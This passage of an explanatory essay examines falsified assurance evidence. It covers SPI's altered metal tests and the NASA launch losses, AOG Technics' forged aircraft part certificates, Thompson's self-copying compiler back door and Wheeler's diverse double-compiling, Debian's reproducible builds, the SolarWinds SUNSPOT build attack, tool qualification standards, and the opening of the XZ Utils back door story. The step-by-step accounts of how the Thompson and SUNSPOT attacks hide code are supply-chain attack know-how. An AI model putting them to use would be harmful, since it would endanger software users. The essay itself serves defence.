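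| | By hand, TDA plant | By computer, main plant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Period | about 1996–2006 | about 2002–2015 |
| Known false results | about 2,019 | at least 4,126 |
| Customers affected | over 200 | about 251 |
| Sales | $2.1 million | $6.8 million |
| Profit | $420,000 | $1.4 million |
| Leader's bonuses, partly tied to production | $170,130 | $51,412 |

The computer figures are too low, since some data no longer exist and a count of altered numbers misses the other shortcuts.

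### The joint in the rocket's nose

Some SPI metal went into frangible joints, which hold two parts of a rocket together until a small explosive charge breaks them. Orbital Sciences' Taurus XL rocket had these joints in its fairing, the two-part cover that protects a satellite during the climb. Two side rails joined the halves lengthwise, and a base ring attached the cover to the rocket. Inside each joint, a detonating fuse ran through a steel tube. When the fuse fired, the tube expanded and cracked the surrounding aluminium along a line designed to be weak. Thrusters then pushed the halves apart.

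On 24 February 2009 the fairing failed to separate during the launch of the Orbiting Carbon Observatory (OCO), a NASA satellite for measuring carbon dioxide. The extra weight left the satellite about 300 metres per second short of orbital speed, and it fell back to Earth near Antarctica. NASA's *Overview of the Orbiting Carbon Observatory (OCO) Mishap Investigation Results* (2009) lists four possible causes: an incomplete break in the base ring, too little electric current, too little gas pressure in the thrusters, and a snagged detonating cord. The investigators had no wreckage to examine and could not choose between them. Their recommendations included using only extrusions with a "traceable pedigree" and testing pieces from each heat-treated lot. The lot tests had a better chance of exposing bad metal, because SPI's certificates could have satisfied a reviewer who checked pedigree on paper.

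Before the next Taurus XL flight, engineers replaced the gas system, added a pressure sensor and took steps to prevent snagging. On 4 March 2011 the fairing failed again, and NASA lost Glory, a satellite for studying airborne particles and the Sun's energy. According to NASA's *Overview of the Glory Mishap Investigation Results for Public Release*, the new sensor data showed that the gas system had worked and the base ring had separated. The investigators traced the problem to the front end of one side rail, which had not fully broken. They suspected that the rubber holder around the fuse had slumped under acceleration and vibration, or that the joint had failed under untested conditions, but again they could not establish a root cause.

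In April 2019, a week after the Justice Department announced its settlement with SPI, NASA attributed the OCO and Glory launch failures to SPI's faulty aluminium. It put the loss from the two missions at more than $700 million but did not break down that figure. The earlier investigations gave costs of $209 million for OCO and $388 million for Glory, or $597 million together. A replacement for OCO reached orbit in July 2014 (Wall, 2019, *NASA Ties Launch Failures of Climate-Science Missions to Aluminum Manufacturer*), so the measurements started more than five years late.

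### What the company admitted

SPI and its parent admitted that they altered the tests and issued false certificates, and that SPI's extrusions went into frangible joints for NASA launches. They did not admit causing the two failures. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*, NASA claims that SPI's processes lacked adequate controls and that its metal caused the failures, but SPI disputes NASA's positions. Apart from the admitted facts, the claims in the civil settlement are allegations on which no court has ruled.

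The agreement's statement of facts mentions neither satellite. It calls the rocket builder "Contractor A", which SpaceNews connects with Orbital through a NASA launch contract awarded in 1998. Its most direct evidence about metal that NASA received concerns a March 2007 order. Those extrusions later failed NASA's tests, although SPI's certificate showed a pass. Nobody has recovered the original computer data, so it is unknown whether an employee altered the result. The statement does not link this order to either lost rocket.

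SPI's employees changed figures that were too low, but it is not obvious why metal below its minimum strength would be harder to break. Softer metal can bend where harder metal would crack, which might explain it. Quartz, reporting on NASA's technical summary, gives a different reason. After testing similar joints, NASA concluded that the parts were probably too thick for the charge. A tensile test doesn't check the thickness of the finished part, so if thickness was the problem, unaltered tensile results might not have saved the missions.

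NASA's explanation is plausible, because both fairings failed to separate and the Glory data suggest that a joint did not break as it should have. But the hardware is lost, and the public evidence does not rule out the slumped fuse holder as the cause. Both sides also had an interest in the answer, since SPI faced claims for damages and NASA had to explain two nearly identical losses. The false certificates were a serious failure whatever caused the 2009 and 2011 losses.

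### Why NASA missed it and how investigators found it

NASA tests some components itself, but its director for launch services, Jim Norman, said in the 2019 statement that it cannot retest every one. It pays suppliers to test and certify the rest. Frangible joints are especially hard to test because firing one destroys it, so a successful test is evidence about similar joints and not about the one on the rocket. The Glory investigators found that earlier qualification tests had mostly used reduced-scale pieces and had not always covered every flight condition. There were also several companies between NASA and the raw test results. SPI made the metal, Ensign-Bickford the joint assembly and Orbital the rocket.

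Visiting SPI's laboratory would not necessarily have helped. Balius told technicians to slow the machine to the proper speed before audits and customer visits.

NASA's inspector general sent SPI a subpoena in April 2013. SPI first supplied black-and-white scans of the paper forms, on which the changes were hard to see. In 2014 investigators asked for the originals. While preparing them, SPI's lawyers noticed numbers in a different colour of ink, because the plant manager was colour-blind and had sometimes picked up the wrong pen.

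The computer changes left no such trace. When the lawyers interviewed Balius, he did not mention them, and his laboratory went on altering results during the investigation. SPI's quality department and lawyers discovered this only in the summer of 2015. Balius later received a three-year prison sentence. SPI pleaded guilty to mail fraud on 13 May 2019 and received three years' probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Hydro Extrusion Portland, INC., f/k/a Sapa Profiles, Inc* (2019). It paid a total of $46.9 million under the criminal and civil settlements.

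### AOG Technics

AOG Technics was a British trader in aircraft parts that Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala ran from a home office in Surrey. Unlike SPI, it didn't make its own metal or run a laboratory. Between January 2019 and July 2023 it sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged release certificates, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Airlines rely on a release certificate when they accept that a part is fit to fly. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine.

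Zamora altered genuine certificates on his computer. He also made false shipping records, which made it look as if AOG had bought directly from manufacturers such as the French company Safran. To make the business look larger, he invented sales and quality managers and sent customers emails and documents in their names. Broderick (2026), in *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence*, reports that the certificates described parts as new or overhauled when they were not.

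In mid-2023 a technician at TAP Air Portugal questioned a supposedly new part. The airline contacted Safran, the apparent source of the part's certificate, and GE Aerospace, Safran's partner in making the engine. The two manufacturers confirmed that the certificate was fake and alerted the authorities. British and European regulators issued warnings on 4 August 2023, and the American regulator followed on 21 September, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *AOG Technics Ltd* (2024).

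Airlines had to ground aircraft while they dealt with the parts. The Serious Fraud Office estimates that airlines and manufacturers lost more than £39.3 million, although the parts had sold for only £6.9 million. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, and on 23 February 2026 a London court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison.

### A changed result and an invented certificate

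In many of the SPI cases, the machine measured the metal correctly, the metal failed, and somebody changed the number afterwards. An investigator who recovers the original result therefore learns about the metal as well as the fraud. However, a technician complained in 2014 that managers had also told staff to invent tests, so some results may have no original to recover.

An AOG certificate was not based on a genuine release of the part, so exposing the forgery leaves the part's condition unknown. Broderick reports that nobody linked any in-service incident to the parts. This is mildly reassuring, but an airline couldn't use it to decide whether a particular part was safe to leave in an engine.

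The certificates also differed in how much evidence of quality they provided while customers still believed them. SPI scrapped some failing metal, so its certificates were some evidence, though no customer could have known how much. Zamora could produce the same certificate for a good part or a bad one. In the tampering calculation for the infusion pump, his certificates correspond to a laboratory that always writes "pass".

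### Defences and their costs

The same defence can work well against one of these frauds and be useless against the other:

| Defence | SPI, by hand | SPI, by computer | AOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retests samples | Likely, in the lots tested | Likely, in the lots tested | Uncertain |
| Customer asks the issuer | Only for outside laboratory reports | No | Yes |
| Machine records results automatically | Yes, if the figures go straight to the certificate | Only if staff cannot edit them | No |
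| Employee reports the fraud | Yes, if someone independent investigates | Yes, if someone independent investigates | No real colleagues to report it |

#### Retesting

Retesting uses up some metal, requires a laboratory fee and takes time. The delay can be short. In the 2002 order, the outside laboratory reported four days after SPI made the metal. However, that laboratory sent its results to SPI, which changed them. For retesting to work, the customer has to cut the sample from the delivered metal and get the report directly from the laboratory.

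Spot checks are better at finding widespread fraud than occasional fraud. If a fraction f of lots is bad and the customer tests n lots at random, the chance of picking at least one bad lot is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 95% chance takes 59 tests when one lot in 20 is bad, and 299 when one in 100 is. SPI's 6,145 known false results average about 14 per customer over 19 years, assuming no customer appears in both schemes, so a buyer who tested a few lots a year could easily have missed them. Testing every lot that goes into a critical part makes more sense. One of the falsified orders for frangible joints, in 2000, was for only five extrusions. Even if every lot is tested, a good sample might come from an uneven lot, and SPI was trying to hide that kind of inconsistency.

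Testing would have been less reliable at detecting AOG's parts, because a used part can have the right dimensions and hardness, and an inspector may not be able to tell how many flights it has made.

#### Asking the issuer

Confirming a certificate takes an email or a telephone call, staff time at both companies, and perhaps a delay while an aircraft waits. Such a check ended the AOG fraud after four and a half years, and could have ended it much earlier. The Serious Fraud Office says that 90% of AOG's revenue came from fraud. If the same share of its certificates was false, two random checks would both have found genuine certificates only about 1% of the time. The check is reliable only if the customer finds the manufacturer's contact details independently, since an email to a name on AOG's paperwork might have reached one of Zamora's invented managers.

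This check would usually have failed with SPI, because SPI issued the certificates and would presumably have confirmed them. It would have worked for the 2002 order if the contractors had called the outside laboratory.

Since the AOG case, an industry coalition has encouraged investment in digital release certificates, which customers can check easily and in bulk if manufacturers sign them digitally. A genuine signature from SPI would not have revealed that the test results on its certificates were altered, and signed records of how software was built have the same limit.

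#### Automatic recording

SPI's owner, Hydro, chose this remedy. Its *Update Testing Practices* (2017) describes new machines that automate tensile testing "in order to prevent manual alterations", at a cost of more than $11 million across its North American plants. The cost had passed $14 million by the time of the settlement, according to Hydro (2019). That is more than seven times the profit SPI made on the falsified orders that investigators counted, but much less than SPI paid in the settlements.

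Moving test records to a computer does not by itself prevent fraud. When an employee told SPI's quality manager about the altered paper forms, the manager replied that new software would soon make such changes impossible. The software produced certificates without the handwritten forms, but it also let laboratory staff edit the results, and Balius's scheme continued in it for about nine years. A useful system would keep the machine's original reading, record every later change and have someone outside the laboratory review those changes. It would also need to record the machine's speed, and an inspector would still have to check how technicians cut the samples. These measures would not have stopped AOG, which could forge a certificate without using a test machine.

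#### Whistleblowing

A hotline is cheap compared with new machinery, but investigating the reports takes time, and the employee who makes a report bears most of the risk. SPI's employees did speak up. The one who found the altered forms told Balius first, who was already running a scheme of his own or would soon start one, and then told the quality manager. In July 2014 a laboratory technician emailed the main plant's manager that he had orders to "fake tests, pass failing material and enter fake data". The technician expected to lose his job if quality managers saw the message. The plant manager passed the matter to the quality manager and did not tell the company's lawyers about the email, and the alterations continued for another year.

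By then NASA's inspector general had been investigating SPI for more than a year, so a report to that office could have exposed the computer scheme much sooner. NASA OIG's *Investigators Ensure Accountability for Fraudsters Who Jeopardize NASA Missions and Personnel* describes a later case in which a tip about another NASA supplier led investigators to review more than 5,000 emails and find at least 191 forged quality documents. The same office's warning signs of fraud include photocopies supplied in place of originals and claims that test records contain no failures. At AOG, Zamora had no real colleagues who might have reported the fraud, and a customer's technician raised the alarm.

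## Compromised build tools: Thompson's compiler and SolarWinds

At SPI and AOG Technics, somebody knowingly issued a false record. A compromised build tool can mislead customers even if everyone who signs a record is honest. Reviewers may carefully check a program's source code and find nothing wrong, and the company may sign the finished program with its own key, but the program can still contain code that none of them has seen. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how to do this with a compiler. In 2020 attackers used a simpler method on a build server at SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, and their code reached up to 18,000 customers.

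### A compiler that copies its own back door

A compiler translates source code, which programmers write and read, into an executable, the machine instructions that a computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) describes a compiler that puts a back door, a hidden way past security, into another program and leaves no trace of it in any source code.

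The method depends on two odd facts about programming. First, a program can print its own complete source code, along with any other text its author includes. Second, a compiler's executable can contain information missing from its source code. Thompson's example is the vertical tab, which C programmers write as "\v" and computers store as the number 11. To add this symbol to a C compiler that is itself written in C, a programmer first writes the number 11 into the source, compiles it and installs the new compiler. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v", because the installed compiler can now translate the symbol. Each later compiler gets the number from the one before it, although the source code no longer contains it.

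Thompson used the same trick to hide malicious code:

1. He added a rule to the compiler's source code. When the compiler translates the Unix login program, it inserts code that accepts a secret password as well as the user's real one.
2. He added a second rule. When the compiler translates its own source code, it inserts both rules into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source and installed the result as the official compiler.
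4. He removed both rules from the source.

Anyone who then reads the source code of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. Recompiling everything from this clean source doesn't help, because the installed compiler puts both rules back.

Despite the attack, reviewers are right if they report that the login program's source contains no back door. But users run the executable, so the argument also depends on the claim that the compiler translated the source faithfully, and reviewing the source provides no evidence for that. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have altered an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead, and that such changes are harder to detect the closer they are to the hardware.

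The tampering calculation for the infusion pump applies here. Suppose that the compiler inserts one back door in a hundred and the rest are in the source. Even reviewers who catch every back door in the source will miss that one, so the likelihood ratio of a clean review cannot exceed 100. More reviewers would not raise this limit, but evidence about the compiler would.

### Checking one compiler with another

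*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) sets out a method for detecting attacks of this kind. Many people in computer security had believed that a successful one could not be detected. The computer scientist Henry Spencer suggested the idea behind the method in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler developed it into a full procedure, with a proof and experiments, in his doctoral dissertation.

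Call the suspect compiler's executable A. Its supplier says that an older compiler, A's parent, produced it from a certain source code. The person checking this needs the source code of both A and the parent, and a second compiler, T, from a different origin. The procedure is:

1. Rebuild A in the way that the supplier describes, using the parent, and check that the result is identical to A.
2. Use T to compile the parent's source code. Call the result stage 1.
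3. Use stage 1 to compile A's source code. Call the result stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with A, bit by bit.

The first step is an experimental control. It exposes missing build instructions and unrecorded settings, which Wheeler found to be common. A malicious compiler can pass this step, though the first version of Thompson's would have failed. Wheeler reports in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a bug made that version one byte longer every time somebody recompiled it. Its users noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, but Thompson was unsure whether they ever realised what was happening.

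Step 4 should produce a match even though two different compilers almost never produce the same executable from the same source. Stage 1 and the parent are different files, but they come from the same source code, so they should behave alike, just as two differently compiled programs for adding 2 and 2 should both print 4. Since a compiler's output is another executable, stage 1 and the parent should produce identical files if both translate A's source code correctly.

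Suppose A contains Thompson's two rules. The rules are not in the source code, and there is no reason to expect T to insert them, so stage 2 will not contain them and the comparison will fail.

The parent and A often have the same source code, because suppliers commonly compile a new compiler with itself so that it benefits from its own improvements. The checker then needs only one set of source code but must still compile it twice.

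#### What the method assumes and what a match proves

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- T, the computers, the comparison program and the means of obtaining the files contain nothing malicious that affects this procedure. T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways.
- T can compile the parent's source code, including any non-standard features of the language that it uses.
- The parent is deterministic when it compiles A, which means that it always produces the same output from the same input. T does not have to be.

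If these hold, a match proves that A corresponds to its source code, but somebody must still read that code to check that it is harmless. Wheeler mentions that one version of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 quietly added calls for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not normally detect that sort of behaviour. It does allow people to use a review of the compiler's source code as evidence about the compiler they run.

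A mismatch proves less than a match, because an innocent difference can cause one. Wheeler's work on tcc, a small C compiler, uncovered a defect in how it handled 8-bit values. Several attempts on GCC, a widely used C compiler, failed before he and a colleague controlled the whole build process. The final result matched bit for bit, including a main file of more than six million bytes. He also tested two small Lisp compilers. The clean one matched, and the other, which another researcher had written to imitate Thompson's attack, did not. It was the only malicious compiler in the dissertation, so the evidence that the method detects attacks comes more from the proof than from the experiments.

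#### How an attacker could defeat it

An attacker has to make one of the assumptions false. Someone who controls the checking computer could replace stage 2 with a copy of A just before the comparison. A compromised operating system could supply a clean copy of A for inspection but run a different one. The checker can counter this by shutting the system down and reading the file directly from the disk.

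The attacker's best option is probably to compromise T as well, but T must then affect the result exactly as A's hidden rules do, or the files will differ. The defender can choose T after the attack, use several compilers in turn, or write one and keep it secret. An attacker who does not know the choice would have to compromise many compilers in advance. Wheeler argues that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where defenders must protect everything and attackers need to find only one weakness.

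The advantage shrinks if the compilers are related. The first publicly acknowledged use of the technique outside Wheeler's own work was on GNU Mes, a small compiler from which people can rebuild a whole operating system. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomes the result but says it raises confidence only somewhat, because the three GCC tests share a compiler family and many system components.

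Users also need access to the source code, or to a third party that has it. Checking hardware this way is much harder, because chips are hard to compare and manufacturers often keep design details secret.

### Reproducible builds

Most known attacks on build tools have been simpler than Thompson's. In the two cases below, the altered tools did harm without copying themselves into later compilers. In 2015 attackers persuaded app developers to use counterfeit copies of Xcode, Apple's development software. Wheeler cites an estimate by the security company FireEye that the copies added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. In Operation ShadowHammer, which Kaspersky Lab disclosed in 2019, attackers changed one line in the development software of at least three gaming companies so that it used the attackers' library instead of a Microsoft one with a similar name.

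A simpler check can catch attacks like these. Other people rebuild the program from the published source code on their own machines and compare the hash of the result with that of the released file. The build must be reproducible, which by the usual definition means that anyone who repeats it from the same source code under the same conditions gets a bit-for-bit identical file (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). If the official build machine has inserted something, the rebuilt file will differ from the released one.

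Comparing build hashes does not replace diverse double-compiling. If everyone uses Thompson's compiler, everyone will get the same back door and the hashes will match.

#### What breaks them

Most failures to reproduce a build have nothing to do with attackers. Levsen, who has worked on the problem for Debian since 2014, ranks timestamps as the most common cause. If a program includes the time of its own build, two builds a minute apart will differ. The next most common cause is the build path, the name of the folder where the build ran, which some tools copy into the finished file. Differences can also come from the order in which a disk lists its files or parallel tasks finish.

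Developers usually fix these differences one package at a time, for example by replacing the current time with the date of the last change to the source code. The work is tedious, but it makes an attacker's change easy to notice, because the change is no longer hidden among hundreds of harmless differences.

#### How far Debian has got

Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of software packages, is one of the largest projects to attempt reproducible builds. Most of its users install executables compiled on Debian's servers. Since 2017 its policy has been that packages "should" build reproducibly. On 10 May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The team's software now keeps a new package out of the next release, codenamed forky, if the package is not reproducible. It also blocks a new version of an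 existing package if the previous version was reproducible and the new one is not.

Levsen runs a service that rebuilds the packages that Debian distributes. His figures for May 2026 include:

| Packages | Rebuilt identically | Source packages with failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Next release, packages for any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| Next release, ordinary PC processors (amd64) | 97.2% | 512 |
| Next release, 64-bit ARM processors | 97.7% | 408 |
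| Current release (trixie), amd64 | 95.6% | 803 |
| Security updates to current release, amd64 | 82.7% | 15 |

The low rate for security updates reflects few packages, but these are updates that users install quickly and with little choice.

The rebuilding service uses the conditions that Debian recorded when it first built each package. Reproducible Builds, which coordinates much of this work, also runs a stress test that deliberately varies the conditions. The stress test gives a lower figure for the next release on amd64, with 95.4% of packages reproducible, 3.3% not reproducible, and most of the rest failing to build. In *Re: bits from the release team*, a follow-up to the announcement, Gevers (2026) acknowledges that some people call the rebuilding service's test "easy" but says it checks what matters to users, which is whether others can reproduce the files they actually run. He is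 right as far as tampering is concerned, but the stress test is more useful for finding fragile packages before they cause trouble.

Maintainers who cannot fix a package can still ask for an exception to the new "must" rule, and the rule does not yet remove older packages that were never reproducible. Levsen suggests aiming for zero failures in the release after next.

Users may also be less protected than a rate of 97% suggests. On one computer Levsen uses as an example, 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible. An attacker who controlled Debian's build servers could choose one of those 60, because a mismatch there would surprise nobody. The other packages are safer only if somebody independent rebuilds them and users pay attention to the result. Levsen counts five or six independent rebuilding services for Debian and asks for more, because users should not have to put all their trust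 in him.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds' Orion software monitors computer networks, so it often has extensive access to them. In 2020 attackers who SolarWinds believes worked for a foreign state added a back door called SUNBURST to Orion's updates. They did this by briefly changing one of the files that the compiler read, without changing the company's stored source code or, as far as the published analyses show, the compiler itself.

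The intruders had plenty of time to study the build process. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* says they had access to its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into Orion. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that customers received an update containing the test code that month, but nobody noticed it.

The program that inserted the real back door was called SUNSPOT. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that helped with the investigation, describes how it worked:

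1. SUNSPOT ran on the build server and checked every second for MsBuild, the Microsoft program that manages compilation.
2. When it found MsBuild running, it read that program's memory to see whether it was building Orion.
3. If so, SUNSPOT checked the hash of a particular source file against a stored value. This probably ensured that the malicious replacement would fit the current version of Orion.
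4. It made a backup of the source file and put the malicious version in its place.
5. MsBuild compiled Orion as usual, with the malicious file included.
6. When MsBuild finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup.

A developer who looked at the build server afterwards would have found the correct source code. The attackers' code also turned off compiler warnings for the lines they had added, so those lines would not appear in the build logs. The attackers could signal SUNSPOT to stop, but it would first finish any replacement in progress, because a half-finished change might have made the build fail and prompted an investigation.

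SolarWinds then signed the compromised software and distributed it through its normal update system, Krebs on Security reports. The affected updates came out between March and June 2020, and in June the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems. SolarWinds says that it investigated and fixed vulnerabilities in Orion during this period without recognising the back door, and that it learned of the attack only on 12 December 2020.

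#### How many customers it affected

In a filing quoted by Paganini (2020), in *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*, SolarWinds said that it had notified about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version. It later explained that up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version. Some never installed it, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the back door could not contact the attackers.

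SolarWinds estimates that the attackers used SUNBURST to hack fewer than 100 customers. It based this on a sample of internet address lookups and had an interest in a low number. However, it says that estimates from the American government and other researchers agree. The larger figure is still the better measure of how far the false assurance spread, because every customer who downloaded an affected version got a signed update that did not match the reviewed source.

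#### True evidence, false conclusion

Much of the evidence that a careful reviewer might have collected about Orion would have been accurate:

| Evidence | What was true | What did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Clean source repository | The attackers had not changed the stored source code | The build used that source code |
| Correct file on the build server after the build | The original file was there again | The compiler had read that file |
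| Build log without suspicious errors or warnings | The build finished normally | Nothing unexpected went into it |
| Valid digital signature | SolarWinds' key had signed this file | The file was what SolarWinds meant to release |
| Hash matching SolarWinds' own copy | The file had not changed on its way to the customer | The file was safe before it left |

SolarWinds said within days that the source repository did not contain the malicious code, in a filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020). This meant the company could repair Orion by rebuilding it from the stored source once it had a trustworthy build system, but it did not protect customers who already had the update.

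The argument failed because the checks covered only the repository and the signed file, and everybody assumed that the build had turned one into the other. The signature made the failure worse, since it gave customers a reason to trust the altered file. Even an SLSA-style provenance record could have named the right repository and build server if the compromised server had supplied the details.

Diverse double-compiling would not have helped either, because there was no sign of anything wrong with the compiler. A reproducible build would have helped if somebody had repeated it on a clean machine. Repeating it on the same server could have triggered the same replacement and produced a matching but compromised build.

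SolarWinds adopted a version of this defence. It now builds its software in three separate environments with different user credentials and compares the results. To go undetected, an attacker would have to compromise all three in the same way. Customers still have to trust SolarWinds' comparison, because they don't have the source code to rebuild Orion themselves. An outside company with access to the source could rebuild it and check the results for them.

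### How safety standards treat tools

The rules on tools in car and aircraft safety standards mostly address accidental faults, such as a bug that makes a compiler introduce an error or a test program miss one.

Under ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, developers answer two questions about how they use a tool. Could a malfunction introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car, or fail to detect one? If so, how confident are they that they would prevent or notice the resulting error? The answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

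| Could a malfunction matter? | Confidence in preventing or detecting the error | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

The name is confusing because TCL3 tools need the most additional evidence. Qualification is the process of showing that a tool is suitable for its intended use, and TCL1 tools don't need it. At the other levels, developers can qualify a tool using its record in earlier projects, an evaluation of how its makers developed it, tests of the tool itself, or its development under a safety standard. For the most safety-critical functions, ISO 26262 gives more weight to tests and to development under a safety standard.

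In aviation, DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified if it replaces or reduces work the standard calls for and nobody checks its output. Its companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify tools at five levels. The highest, TQL-1, applies to tools that could insert an error into the most critical airliner software, and is roughly as demanding as the rules for that software. The lowest, TQL-5, covers many tools that can only fail to detect an error. Developers must show that such a tool does what they need where they use it, but they do not have to examine how its makers wrote it.

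Developers often do not need to qualify a compiler, because they test the executable it produces. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires extra checks if the compiler produces machine instructions that are not directly traceable to the source code.

### Accidental faults and malicious ones

This scheme makes sense for accidents. Suppose that a fault in a compiler affects one program in a thousand, and its developers test it on 10,000 varied programs and check the results properly. The chance that they miss the fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. (The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the test programs are a fair sample.)

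The same tests might be useless against Thompson's compiler. It behaves normally unless it is compiling the login program or itself, so a test suite without those two programs would give the same results for the honest and the malicious compiler, making the likelihood ratio 1. Even compiling the login program might not expose the problem, because ordinary passwords would still work and the tester would have to guess the secret one. In Wheeler's experiment with the Lisp compilers, the honest and malicious versions translated a factorial program into identical code and differed only on the login program.

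A tool's good record in use has the same weakness. Millions of hours without a failure are good evidence that it has no common accidental faults, but attackers try to avoid causing visible failures. Customers used compromised versions of Orion for months before anyone told SolarWinds about the attack.

Evaluating a tool's development process could give some protection if assessors check who can change the tool, who controls its build server and whether others can rebuild it. An evaluation that covers only programming rules and review records would miss Thompson's attack, because his final source code contained no trace of it.

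The extra checks under DO-178C come closer to what is needed because they cover the machine instructions, but developers often perform them on samples of typical source code. A compiler altered to attack one particular program would translate those samples correctly. Analysts would need to examine the delivered executable, using tools that the same attacker had not altered.

The lighter treatment of test tools is also hard to defend if an attack is possible. If a defect that testing should catch has a 1% chance of being present, and the test tool has an independent 1% chance of missing it, both happen together once in 10,000 cases. An attacker who can insert a defect and alter the tool can make both happen, so the risk then depends on the attacker's chance of success. Attackers have since used a security scanner to get into other companies' systems, so even a tool that only reads code needs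 protection.

The compiler used at SolarWinds could have passed the strictest qualification and still produced a compromised Orion, because it apparently translated malicious input correctly. Qualification covers only the tool, so an assessor would need separate evidence about the server it ran on and the files it received.

Conventional methods are of some use against attackers. They can catch accidental faults in malicious tools, such as the one that made Thompson's compiler grow, and they keep the careful records of tool versions and settings needed for any later rebuild. But a qualification certificate alone is almost no evidence that a tool is free of a well-hidden back door.

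#### Extending the methods to malice

Developers can extend their argument by adding malicious tools to the threats it must cover, as in the infusion pump case. ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, requires organisations to manage tools that can affect security, for instance by controlling access to them. Such controls make tampering less likely, but a customer can't use them to find out whether it has happened.

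A stronger approach is to prove that a compiler translates correctly. CompCert, a compiler for most of C, has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the source program. This removes whole classes of accidental error. But Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, points out that verified compilers do not protect the integrity of the source code or its dependencies. The proof would not have stopped SUNSPOT from replacing a source file. Another compiler must also compile CompCert itself, so Thompson's attack remains possible unless someone checks that step too.

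Diverse double-compiling was meant from the start to counter deliberate attacks, and others have begun to build on it. Wheeler describes a 2023 master's thesis in which Niklas Rosencrantz applies the method to cryptocurrency software and tries out a Thompson-style attack for a hypothetical theft of bitcoin. In his dissertation, Wheeler also suggests that governments could require suppliers of compilers for critical software to hand over the source code and build instructions, so that government specialists could perform the check and publish the hashes of compilers that pass. This would be expensive for proprietary tools, and suppliers might resist, but it would give a car maker evidence that did not depend on the supplier's honesty.

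Developers could bring these checks into the existing standards without inventing new levels. ISO 26262 already considers how likely developers are to notice a tool's errors. To claim high confidence against malice as well as accidents, they could show that an independent team had rebuilt the delivered software on separate machines, with an unrelated compiler in the chain, and obtained the same file. A rebuild on separate machines would probably have been enough to expose the SolarWinds attack, because the malicious code was not in the repository. If the attackers had got the code accepted into the repository, even an untampered rebuild would have included it.

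## XZ Utils: a trusted maintainer and a back door hidden in test files

Whoever hid a back door in XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools, already had permission to publish new versions, whereas the SolarWinds attackers had to break into a company. Someone using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, helped with the project for more than two years and became one of its two maintainers. In February 2024 Tan released a version that would have let the attackers run commands on other people's servers. A software developer noticed that logins had become half a second slower and exposed the attack on 29 March, before the version had reached most users.

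### From a compression library to remote login

XZ Utils compresses files and restores them exactly. Its core is liblzma, a library that other programs can load. Many Linux systems use XZ to unpack new software. Enyedi cites a 2025 count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on it directly or indirectly. Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby since 2009.

The attackers targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions modify its login server to notify systemd, the program that starts and manages services, when the server is ready. The modified server loads systemd's library, which loaded liblzma, so anyone who controlled liblzma could run code inside the login server. An assurance case that listed only the dependencies chosen by OpenSSH's developers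 would have omitted XZ.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) dates Tan's first contribution to October 2021. That contribution and the ones that followed were harmless. In spring 2022 two people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer", Kumar wrote. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and by the end of June he was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Cox thinks the complainers were probably invented to put pressure on Collin. By December 2022 Tan could change the code repository directly.

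Most of Tan's work was unremarkable. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) analysed 1,020 commits (recorded changes to a project's files) and found that Tan contributed more documentation and translation than source code, and that only eight commits were malicious. Tan also reviewed other people's code, answered users' questions and set up the project's new home on the hosting site GitHub, which gave Tan control of it. Przymus and Durieux acknowledge that this pattern is hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic volunteer's work.

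In notes on the website of Tukaani, the small project behind XZ, Collin reviews Tan's commits and marks most of the work before 2024 as "OK", with some ordinary bugs and disagreements over style. He also found nothing malicious in the archives Tan made for five earlier releases. Anyone who judged Tan on past work would have had two years of accurate and favourable evidence.

Hindsight can also make innocent changes look sinister. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Tan changed the project's security policy to limit the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Collin writes that he had already asked Tan to simplify some related forms, and that simplifying the policy seemed reasonable too.

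### Test files and an altered archive

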